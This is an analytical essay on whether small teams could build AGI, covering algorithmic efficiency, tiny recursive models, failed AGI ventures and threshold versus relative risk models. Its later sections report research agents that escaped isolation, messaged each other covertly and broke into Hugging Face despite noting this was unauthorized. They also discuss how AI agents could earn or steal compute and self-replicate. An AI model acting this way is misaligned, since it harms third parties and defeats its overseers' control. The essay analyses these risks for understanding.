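*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the transformer's advantage more directly. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that the researchers could test in tiny models gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for data, specialized sub-networks and splitting text into tokens raised the gain to about 76 times, which is about 1/290 of the earlier estimate.

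They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that reads text one token at a time, in a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 as the models improved. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The researchers conclude that better algorithms have helped builders with large budgets much more than those with small budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold.

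The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The researchers say that better settings for the LSTMs might reduce that factor. Using 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $27,000 in late 2026, so a small group can already train at the scale where these gains are supposed to be large.

Recognizing the next such idea may be harder than paying to use it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, but they recommended too little data, partly because their experiments were small. DeepMind corrected this two years later with its Chinchilla scaling work, after experiments that would cost about $215,000 today. A small team can make the same kind of mistake and never run the larger experiments needed to discover it.

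Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that at leading labs a "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. With its whole $1 million, a small group could rent 38 H100s for a year, which is near the bottom of that range.

### Two tiny models that solve puzzles

In June 2025 a small team seemed to have found a much cheaper way to make AI reason. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples. It beat some much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the test on which Johan Land set his record. HRM's design was inspired by the brain, with one part that works on details and another that updates less often and guides the first. Most of the nine authors worked at Sapient Intelligence,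 a start-up in Singapore.

Four months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory got better results with a simpler network. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calls it the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. It has about 7 million parameters and solves a puzzle like this:

1. The network receives the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers.
2. It revises the scratchpad six times.
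3. It revises the answer once, using the scratchpad.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 twice more, which completes a round.
5. It starts another round with the new answer and scratchpad, for up to 16 rounds.

During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after every round. The table shows the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports.

| Test | HRM | TRM | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
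| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Finding the shortest path through a large maze | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% | 15.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% | 1.3% |

Training TRM on the ARC puzzles took four H100s about three days, or roughly $850 at late-2026 prices. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the work won first prize among the papers in the 2025 contest. It is about as close to a lone inventor's work as recent research gets, although a Canadian research institute and a national computing organization supplied computing resources.

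But both models are specialized. Researchers train them separately for each kind of puzzle, and the version of TRM that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program. The language models in the comparison had no special training for these puzzles, and the best, Grok 4, still beat TRM on both ARC tests.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also casts doubt on whether HRM's brain-inspired design explains its success. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced the design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score on public puzzles dropped by only about five points. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more, and going from one round of revision to eight during training doubled the score.

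HRM also needs to train on a puzzle's solved examples before it can attempt that puzzle. It learns to associate each puzzle's identification number with a rule, so it can't use a number it hasn't seen. TRM has the same weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's score falls to zero if the number is blank or wrong, and attributes about 11 points of the score to voting over 1,000 attempts.

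Sapient has since applied the design to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 16 GPUs in under two days, for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU and 84.5% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters score in the same range but took roughly 100 to 400 times as much computation to train.

Most of that improvement came from the training method, not the new design. The model learned from questions paired with answers, a format much closer to the exams than ordinary text is. With the same computation and data, an ordinary transformer scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it to predict only the answers, and letting it read each question as a whole, raised the score to 53.2%. Switching to HRM added 7.5 points. Public collections of questions and answers also often contain text that larger models wrote,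 so the $1,500 may leave out the cost of training those models, as the price of a distilled model does.

The comparison with TRM shows that rankings can change with size. TRM had beaten HRM on every puzzle test, but Wang and colleagues found that TRM's training became unstable at 1 billion parameters. They were testing a rival to their own design, so someone else should check the result. HRM-Text is far from the frontier, since GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. Nobody has shown that HRM-Text's advantage would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

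### From an idea to a frontier system

Turning the transformer into frontier systems took far more computation than inventing it. GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper, and Grok 4 about 12 million times as much. The number of authors also grew, from four on OpenAI's GPT-1 paper to 31 on its GPT-3 paper two years later. Inventing the transformer did not guarantee Google the lead, because OpenAI could build both models on the idea Google had published.

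Image generation is the best counterexample. The latent diffusion paper used one A100 for its main comparisons, and in 2022 the method became the basis of Stable Diffusion, one of the leading image generators at the time. Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 A100-hours, which the start-up Stability AI valued at $600,000. A small group could have afforded that final run, but Stability AI had a large cluster, and an image generator is a much narrower system than AGI.

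A small team could therefore plausibly supply a missing idea for AGI, but the large labs would probably be the first to build a powerful system with it. The transformer made large training runs more worthwhile, so companies spent more on them. A small team could build the system itself only if its idea made such spending unnecessary, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like algorithm.

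## What became of small ventures that aimed at general AI

Many small organizations have tried to build general AI, and none has clearly succeeded. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) compiled the fullest list of them for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*.

### The 2020 count

The researchers started from a similar 2017 survey that had found 45 projects. They read three more years of the field's journal and conference papers, and searched Google, the code site GitHub and the company database Crunchbase. A project counted as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even an update to its website. Groups that just trained neural networks counted only if they said they were trying to build AGI, since including all of them would have swamped the list. This left 72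 active projects.

| Size | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5–15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15–30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30–50 | 2 (Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious) |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 (Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI) |

Nearly three-quarters of the 72 projects had about 15 people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Private companies ran 39 projects, universities 15, publicly traded companies six, nonprofits six and governments three, while seven had no institution behind them. Four projects fall under two of these headings. Only 18 projects had a dedicated safety effort, and four dismissed safety concerns.

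The count is probably too low, because the researchers searched mostly in English and could see only what projects made public. They also defined AGI broadly, including any system that can reason across many domains, even if far less well than a person. They left out another 39 organizations that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

Twelve of the 45 projects from 2017 had stopped by 2020. Most were academic, and several ended when the professor in charge retired or took another job. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2020, so the number of ventures in late 2026 is unknown.

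### Cyc

Cyc, one of the oldest projects on the list, was started in 1984 by the computer scientist Doug Lenat at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He later ran it from his own company, Cycorp. His approach came out of an earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped finding interesting things because it couldn't invent good new rules. Lenat concluded that a machine needs a great deal of common sense before it can keep learning.

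In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) describes Lenat's plan for Cyc, which was to write knowledge about the world as statements of logic that the computer could combine to reach conclusions. For example, a program can infer that a customer didn't place an order in June from the statements that the customer died in May and that dead people buy nothing. Once people had typed in enough statements, Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. In the 1980s Lenat expected this to take about ten years.

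Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million statements, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work, according to a history of the project quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per statement. It also averages $5 million and 50 people a year over forty years, so Cyc had the steady support that most small ventures lack. Much of the money came from American military and intelligence agencies.

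In 2016, Cyc turned to commercial work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a new company, Lucid, used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a question, such as one about infections after a certain heart procedure, and see the chain of reasoning behind each match. The system was useful, but ordinary database software could do much of the same work. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had still not begun to teach itself in the way he had predicted.

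### Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, who helped make "AGI" the name of a research field, has run a series of ventures since 1997. The first, a New York start-up called Webmind, closed in 2001 after the dot-com crash. He and some former colleagues then founded Novamente, which supported itself partly by consulting. In 2008 he started the OpenCog Foundation to work with developers around the world on building an open-source system based on the same ideas.

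OpenCog was based on the idea that general intelligence would emerge from several methods working on one shared store of knowledge. The store, called AtomSpace, held facts and the links between them. It was connected to a vision system, a program that evolved other small programs to fit data, and a set of rules for analysing sentences. A 2011 roadmap listed stages of development ending in full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021.

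By 2019 OpenCog was nowhere near general AI. Its vision system could recognize handwritten digits but had never run on hardware powerful enough for harder problems. The language rules were brittle, the AtomSpace knowledge database worked badly when spread over many computers, and nobody had joined the parts into a working whole. Linas Vepstas, an original developer, compared AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. Goertzel agreed that huge amounts of hardware would help, but thought people underrated the speedup that better algorithms could bring.

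He was also working on other ventures. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (2021) lists him as chief scientist of the investment company Aidyia from 2011 to 2015 and of the robot maker Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which raised about $36 million by selling its own cryptocurrency.

Goertzel gives his more recent explanation in a 2026 post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. He says that a system with so many parts produces good results only when they all work together, which makes it hard to pursue while chasing short-term rewards, and that his group has only in the last few years built infrastructure that can run it at the necessary scale. That may be true, but until the parts are running together, outsiders can't tell whether such a design is nearly finished or will never work. In the same post, he announces another organization, OpenBGI, and says that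 human-level AGI could come in 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. Goertzel gives the date as 2029 in a debate recorded the same year, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

### Numenta, Vicarious, Voss and GoodAI

Jeff Hawkins, who had made his fortune with the Palm handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 and paid for much of it himself. Like Byrnes, he thought that the cortex uses one general learning method that engineers could copy. Numenta's software learned sequences and detected unusual events, for example on a company's servers, but it never became a serious rival to mainstream neural networks. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that made other people's language models run faster on ordinary processors. Hawkins's brain research continues as a separate nonprofit.

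Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left and started Vicarious in 2010. He also took ideas from the cortex and raised well over $100 million, which puts Vicarious slightly above the limit for a small venture. In 2017 its researchers showed that their vision system could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after far less training than standard networks needed. The company then concentrated on industrial robots, and Google's parent company bought it in 2022. According to Goertzel, George now leads an AGI programme at the Astera Institute, which has committed over $1 billion to it.

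Peter Voss founded his first AGI company in 2001, with a staff of about a dozen. He wanted to build a single system that would keep learning from experience, as a child does. The work led to SmartAction, which automates telephone calls for companies, and later to Aigo, which makes chatbots. Fitzgerald and colleagues list his AGi3 project as one of only three that openly gave profit as a goal.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which Voss co-wrote, argues that hardly anyone has worked on AGI directly. Companies need impressive demonstrations to get their next round of funding, so even the dedicated ones fall into what the paper calls the "Narrow AI Trap". Engineers use their own intelligence to solve a particular problem, and the system doesn't become any better at solving problems by itself. This is a persuasive description of Voss's own companies and several others, but the paper is much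 less persuasive when it excludes language models from direct work on AGI. They have since become far more general than anything these ventures built.

Marek Rosa, a Slovak video-game entrepreneur, founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 and put $10 million of his own money into it to avoid pressure from investors. He wanted to build agents that acquire skills gradually and use each one to learn the next. GoodAI and Vicarious both explicitly rejected profit as a goal, but both ended up working on products. GoodAI worked on autonomous drones and a game with AI characters.

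### Keen Technologies

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 and raised $20 million. He had said that the code for AGI would probably be short enough for one person to write. In 2023 the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton joined him, and they gave 2030 as their target for a prototype of AGI.

Keen has only a handful of researchers, and they study how a system can learn continuously from its own experience. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that plays Atari games on a real console, using a camera to see the screen and motors to move the joystick. DeepMind's program had learned such games in 2013, but in a simulator that pauses until the program chooses a move. A real game continues while the software calculates, and the joystick takes time to respond, so methods that do well in simulation can fail.

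This is a sensible way to study learning, but it is a very long way from AGI. As of late 2026 the target date is still years away, so it is too early to count Keen as a failure. If it spent the whole $20 million renting H100s at late-2026 prices, it could do about 10²⁵ operations. That is half the computation used to train GPT-4, or enough for ten lifetimes of learning on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. Keen therefore has enough money to test an idea like Byrnes's if it finds one.

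### Whether DeepMind and OpenAI are exceptions

DeepMind and OpenAI also began as small groups that openly aimed at AGI. Three people founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and one of them, Shane Legg, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. Google bought the company in 2014, soon after the Atari result, reportedly for about £400 million. From then on, DeepMind could use Google's money and computers.

OpenAI started in December 2015 with about ten researchers and engineers and pledges of $1 billion, most of which it never received. In 2017 it spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing, which a small venture could have afforded. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, and Microsoft invested the first billion. In 2024 its research computing cost about $5 billion, over 600 times its 2017 cloud bill.

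The history of both companies is encouraging for a small team that wants to start work on general AI, but it doesn't suggest that a small team could finish, since both built their most general systems only after they had become organized labs. The record is also biased, because a small venture that gets impressive results attracts buyers and investors and stops being small. The ventures that stay small are mostly those with unimpressive results. To build AGI while still small, a venture would have to go from unimpressive results to AGI very quickly, as Byrnes expects, or keep its progress secret and turn down the money.

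A large budget was not enough to produce AGI either. The other two large projects in the 2020 survey, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, set out to simulate brains in detail. The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million over ten years and ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain.

Some people think OpenAI has already built general AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) examines two statements from September 2026. Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the new model GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. The AGI Society isn't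 neutral, since its leader, Goertzel, is building a rival system. Even if Huang and Brockman are right, OpenAI is one of the richest companies in the field rather than a small venture.

### Why the ventures fell short

The table gives the most likely causes for each venture.

| Venture | Started | Outcome | Most likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984 | Never learned by itself | Wrong method |
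| Webmind | 1997 | Closed in 2001 | Lost funding |
| Novamente and OpenCog | 2001 and 2008 | Parts never worked together | Wrong method or too little computing power, with little money |
| Voss's companies | 2001 | Telephone and chat software | Turn to products |
| Numenta | 2005 | Software for other people's models | Wrong or unfinished method, then a turn to products |
| Vicarious | 2010 | Sold in 2022 | Turn to products |
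| GoodAI | 2014 | Games and drones | Turn to products |
| Keen Technologies | 2022 | Unfinished | – |

Cyc is the clearest case of a venture that used the wrong method. It took forty years and $200 million, enough to pay for GPT-3's training computation about 300 times at late-2026 prices. A faster computer would not have removed the need for people to write Cyc's statements of common sense. Language models later learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text.

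Turning to products is the most common outcome, and it often happens because the general system isn't working. A working general system would have been the best product of all, and a company without one still has to pay its staff. The engineers then stop working on the general system, which removes whatever chance it had left. Rosa and Hawkins could fund research themselves and their companies still turned to products, which suggests that disappointing results mattered at least as much as investors did.

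It is harder to judge how often computing power was the real obstacle. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human lifetime of learning takes two million times as much computation as AlexNet's training did in 2012. Doing that much computation in a year would have required roughly 60,000 gaming cards of the kind AlexNet used, and the cards alone would have cost $30 million. GoodAI, Numenta and OpenCog could not have paid for that. If one of them had found the right algorithm, it might have seen only mediocre results on toy problems and given up. The same computation costs about $2 million in late 2026.

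### What a few dozen failures can show

Fitzgerald and colleagues list 40 AGI projects that had stopped by 2020. If these were 40 independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 7.2%. The record therefore rules out a high chance of success per attempt, but it is consistent with both one in twenty and one in a million.

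A single best guess needs an assumption about how likely success was before anyone tried. If the first attempt had a chance of 1 in *k*, a standard way of updating gives the following chance after *n* failures:

chance for the next attempt = 1 / (*k* + *n*)

Setting *k* to 2 gives Laplace's rule, which treats every possible value of *p* as equally likely at the start.

| Assumed chance for the first attempt | Chance for the next, after 40 failures | Chance that at least one of the next 40 succeeds |
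|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 42 (2.4%) | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 140 (0.7%) | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,040 (0.1%) | 4% |

Laplace's rule starts from the implausible assumption that the first attempt at AGI had an even chance of working. In a report, the funder Open Philanthropy applied the rule to how long AGI would take, found "severe problems" with the calculation, and replaced it with a family of rules whose starting point comes from common sense and comparable cases. Someone who gave the first attempt a 1 in 1,000 chance would barely change their estimate after the 40 failures, so the result depends mostly on the starting assumption and very little on the ventures.

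Several of the attempts also shared staff or ideas, as Numenta and Vicarious did, so if one had the wrong theory, the others probably did too. Forty failures of related ideas are therefore weaker evidence than forty independent failures, and they provide little evidence about an idea that nobody in those circles had.

The bigger difficulty is that *p* has probably changed. Every project that had stopped by 2020 did so before a small group could download a capable language model, and nearly all stopped before GPT-3 existed. Those teams had to build vision, language and common sense themselves before they could test a theory of general intelligence. A new venture can get much of that from existing models and use coding agents for most of the engineering. Even Goertzel, who thinks language models are only one component of AGI, now offers an agent called OmegaClaw, which combines a language model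 with his own software for memory and logical reasoning. The old failures are good evidence about hand-written knowledge and about running a general system on the hardware of the time, but a venture that starts from a language model depends on neither.

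## When a small builder's system would be dangerous

If one of these ventures succeeds, or a hobbyist downloads a model good enough to count as AGI, the large labs will probably already have had equally capable systems for months or years. Whether the small builder's system is still dangerous depends on what it takes to cause a catastrophe, and writers on AI risk tend to assume one of two answers.

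In the threshold model, any system above some level of capability can cause a catastrophe, no matter what systems other people have. In the relative model, the danger depends on how far the system trails the systems defenders use. A hacking agent that could break into most companies today might achieve little in 2030 if those companies have used better agents to fix their software by then.

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI assumes that an AGI becomes dangerous above some threshold of capability. Nick Bostrom gives a more general version of this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As one example, he imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials.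 Even a government with better weapons could do little to protect its cities in that world.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown lean towards the relative model. They suggest that a leader can use its stronger models to detect and block attacks by smaller builders' weaker ones, and that it can run many more copies than they can. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before smaller groups catch up a "critical period", in which governments and companies can prepare.

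The three researchers acknowledge that defenders may not always win. A leader may fail to notice a dangerous ability in its model until the model is widely available. Attack may also be much easier than defence, especially in biology, where even a superior model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped design. And some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. They point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialized program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost about $200 at late-2026 prices.

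### What the lag buys

Both models start from the same simple sum:

date small builders reach T = date the frontier reaches T + lag

Suppose the frontier reaches T in January 2030. If a developer publishes an equally good model six months later, hobbyists have it in July 2030. If nobody publishes one, and the first training run cost $1 billion, a group with $1 million could train its own in late 2033, assuming the compute required falls by a factor of six each year and chip prices stay constant.

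| | Threshold model | Relative model |
|---|---|---|
| What a six-month lag buys | Six months to stop others from reaching T | Defenders who stay six months ahead |
| What a longer lag changes | The date of the danger | The size of the defenders' advantage |
| What ends the protection | The lag runs out | Small builders catch up, or defenders don't use their lead |

In the threshold model, small builders matter only if the world survives the leaders' systems. If it does, the small builders' lag behind the leaders is the time available for something like Yudkowsky's pivotal act, or for an agreement that controls chips and published models. A lag of four years is much better for that than one of six months, but only if someone acts during it.

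In the relative model, defenders keep their advantage for as long as open models lag behind. In January, METR measured the time horizon as doubling every 89 days. At that rate, a six-month lead lets the defenders' agents handle tasks about four times as long. But the lead protects only organizations that use it. If a leading model finds a flaw six months before open models can, a company that takes nine months to install the fix is exposed for three months.

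There is some evidence that early access helps companies find flaws in their software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social-media post summarizing a paper that compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the companies, so early access may not explain the whole difference, and the disclosed flaws still have to be fixed.

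*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 30 September, identifies the model as the open-weight GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, so it isn't a neutral judge. If its claim is right, the critical period for this level of hacking lasted six months at most. Only one of the 13 companies with early access to Mythos was a bank.

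### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best evidence of what a small builder may one day have to control comes from a large lab. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of what followed. That model had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

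The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in shared internal software and another way to get online. They then went looking for answers to their exercises and, without any person telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. An outside investigation by METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

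Much of this effort was unnecessary because most of the agents already had the right answers. Some kept going after reading online that the grading software also checked the method, but OpenAI's version did not. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed during the incident. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorized, then continued anyway.

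OpenAI, an organized lab with a security team, took nearly ten weeks to understand what the agents were doing. An agent left the first message on 12 May. One OpenAI team saw some of the activity later that month, but the company didn't connect it to Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI could then stop the agents because they were running on its computers. The incident was therefore a temporary loss of control, and much more serious than MJ Rathbun's insulting blog post.

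Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate an attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an automated system based on language models raised the alarm. The company then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the attackers had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the attack records looked much like a new attack. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

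This complicates the relative model, since the defenders couldn't use the best existing AI models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the cleanup, but by then the agents had taken credentials and some private data. Better ordinary security would also have helped. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, and recommends old precautions such as isolating any system that runs outside code.

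### How many agents a small builder could run

A small builder with an equally capable model would have far less hardware to run it on. The limit is easy to write down:

copies running at once = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each agent

AISI's hardest hacking test gives a rough idea of how many tokens a second one busy agent needs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. That total probably includes text the model reads again at every step. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for replies or for programs to finish might need only 100 tokens a second.

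The hardware totals in this table are assumed round numbers of a plausible size. Real speeds vary widely with the software and the length of each agent's record.

| Hardware | Open model | Assumed tokens per second | Busy agents (1,300 each) | Slow agents (100 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B at 4 bits | 4,000 | 3 | 40 |
| Eight H100s | GLM-5.2, compressed | 13,000 | 10 | 130 |

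Limited memory may lower these numbers. The Qwen model leaves about 14 of the gaming card's 32 gigabytes free, and each agent needs some of that for its own record, so 40 agents with long records probably wouldn't fit.

Renting eight H100s costs $23.60 an hour, so a hobbyist's $10,000 pays for ten busy agents for about 18 days. Anthropic's 30,000 agents outnumber them by 3,000 to one. If AGI-level agents were only as good as skilled people, ten of them could do about as much as a small company working around the clock. They could do serious harm but probably couldn't overpower a society with thousands of times as many equally good agents. A system far better than people at planning or deception might not need so many copies, and the threshold model is most plausible for such a system.

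A small group could briefly afford a much bigger swarm. On the same assumptions, 1,200 busy agents need 960 H100s, which would cost about $410,000 for six days. If the agents were slow, 80 chips would be enough and would cost about $34,000. The group would still have to find a provider with that many chips available, and a model as good as OpenAI's might need more hardware than GLM-5.2 does.

### Earning or stealing more computing power

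A system limited to ten copies might try to pay for more. Each copy has to earn $2.36 an hour to cover its share of the rent. If each earned twice that, the system could rent a second server with the surplus, and the number of copies could keep doubling as long as there were enough customers and chips.

A system that can do skilled work should easily earn $2.36 an hour at first. But anyone can download the same model and offer the same service, and this competition would push the price of the work towards the cost of running the model. The labs would also be selling better agents. A small builder's system could therefore grow quickly if it were ahead of everyone else's, but growth would be much harder for an ordinary copy of a public model.

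Theft has no such limit on profit. In the July incident, agents showed they can take over other people's machines by gaining administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters and one of OpenAI's. But most hacked computers would be useless for running more copies of a large model, which takes hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. The suitable machines are mostly in data centres. With chips scarce in late 2026, an owner would probably notice if a rack worth hundreds of dollars an hour stopped running its usual work.

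AISI tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI system would need to master before it could copy itself across the internet. The tasks include obtaining computing power and keeping control of a network of machines. Results from the third quarter of 2025 showed improvement in several of these skills, but AISI stresses that the tests used controlled, simplified settings, often with imitations of real services such as cloud providers and payment companies. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing all of them doesn't prove that it can, because RepliBench tests the steps separately rather than the whole process.

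Those results are more than a year old, and the models have changed a lot since. The agents in the July incident got past real security controls rather than simulated ones, but they did not have to find computers to run on, because OpenAI paid for theirs throughout.

### When open models reach the same level

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If the same lag applies from July 2026, open models would match OpenAI's unreleased research model in hacking in January or February 2027. The true date is probably later, because Barry's lag compares released models. OpenAI says only that open models will reach comparable capabilities "soon".

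On some tests, open models already come close to restricted ones. In November, the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. Mediafax reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

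Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes another November test, with a more worrying result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, the best of seven models. It also went outside its assigned work on at least 4.5% of leads, against less than 2.5% for the others. The firm that ran the test sells security software, and it used its own scaffold, so the numbers might differ with other scaffolds.

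Frontier models have improved again since then. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Still, defenders with access to these models should have a large advantage over anyone using an open model at the July level. In the threshold model that advantage wouldn't matter, but the agents in the July incident harmed two companies before people stopped them, and nothing about the incident suggests that they were near T.

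Breakthrough Journal draws a more sceptical conclusion from the incident, blaming artificial conditions: impossible tasks, a badly secured test environment, disabled safeguards and a nearly unlimited computing budget. It adds that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That is a fair point about commercial products, but apart from the budget, the conditions it blames are close to normal for hobbyists. They can strip out the safeguards, set an absurd goal and run the agent on a home computer with no isolation, and they have done versions of all three.

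Many people who worry about open models are worried about misuse. In November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year open-weight models could become so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. His example, reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), is users removing the safeguards and making biological weapons. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) says that developers and government institutes now regard a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, and it offers nine testable predictions about the first one. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, however, argues that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical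 and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. A free model that costs a few dollars per attempt is cheap, but novices in the laboratory trial often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, so it may not be reliable for them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended open models the same month. It called the idea that they are inherently dangerous "misguided" and argued that restrictions would do more harm, by weakening competition and giving the government too much control. It also cited their use in Hugging Face's defence, which is a good example of what open models are for, though it wrongly named Claude as the attacker. But Cato was mostly answering the claim that an open model is riskier than an equally powerful closed one. It said little about what happens if a published model turns out to be dangerous and nobody can recall it.

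Because nobody can stop software from spreading, Russell wants manufacturers to build into every chip a security lock that users can't remove. He also calls for a shutdown code that a dangerous model could neither disable nor erase by copying itself, though he admits this would be hard to build. These locks would work in either model of danger, but only on new chips, so the gaming cards and H100s that people already own would still run whatever their owners had downloaded.
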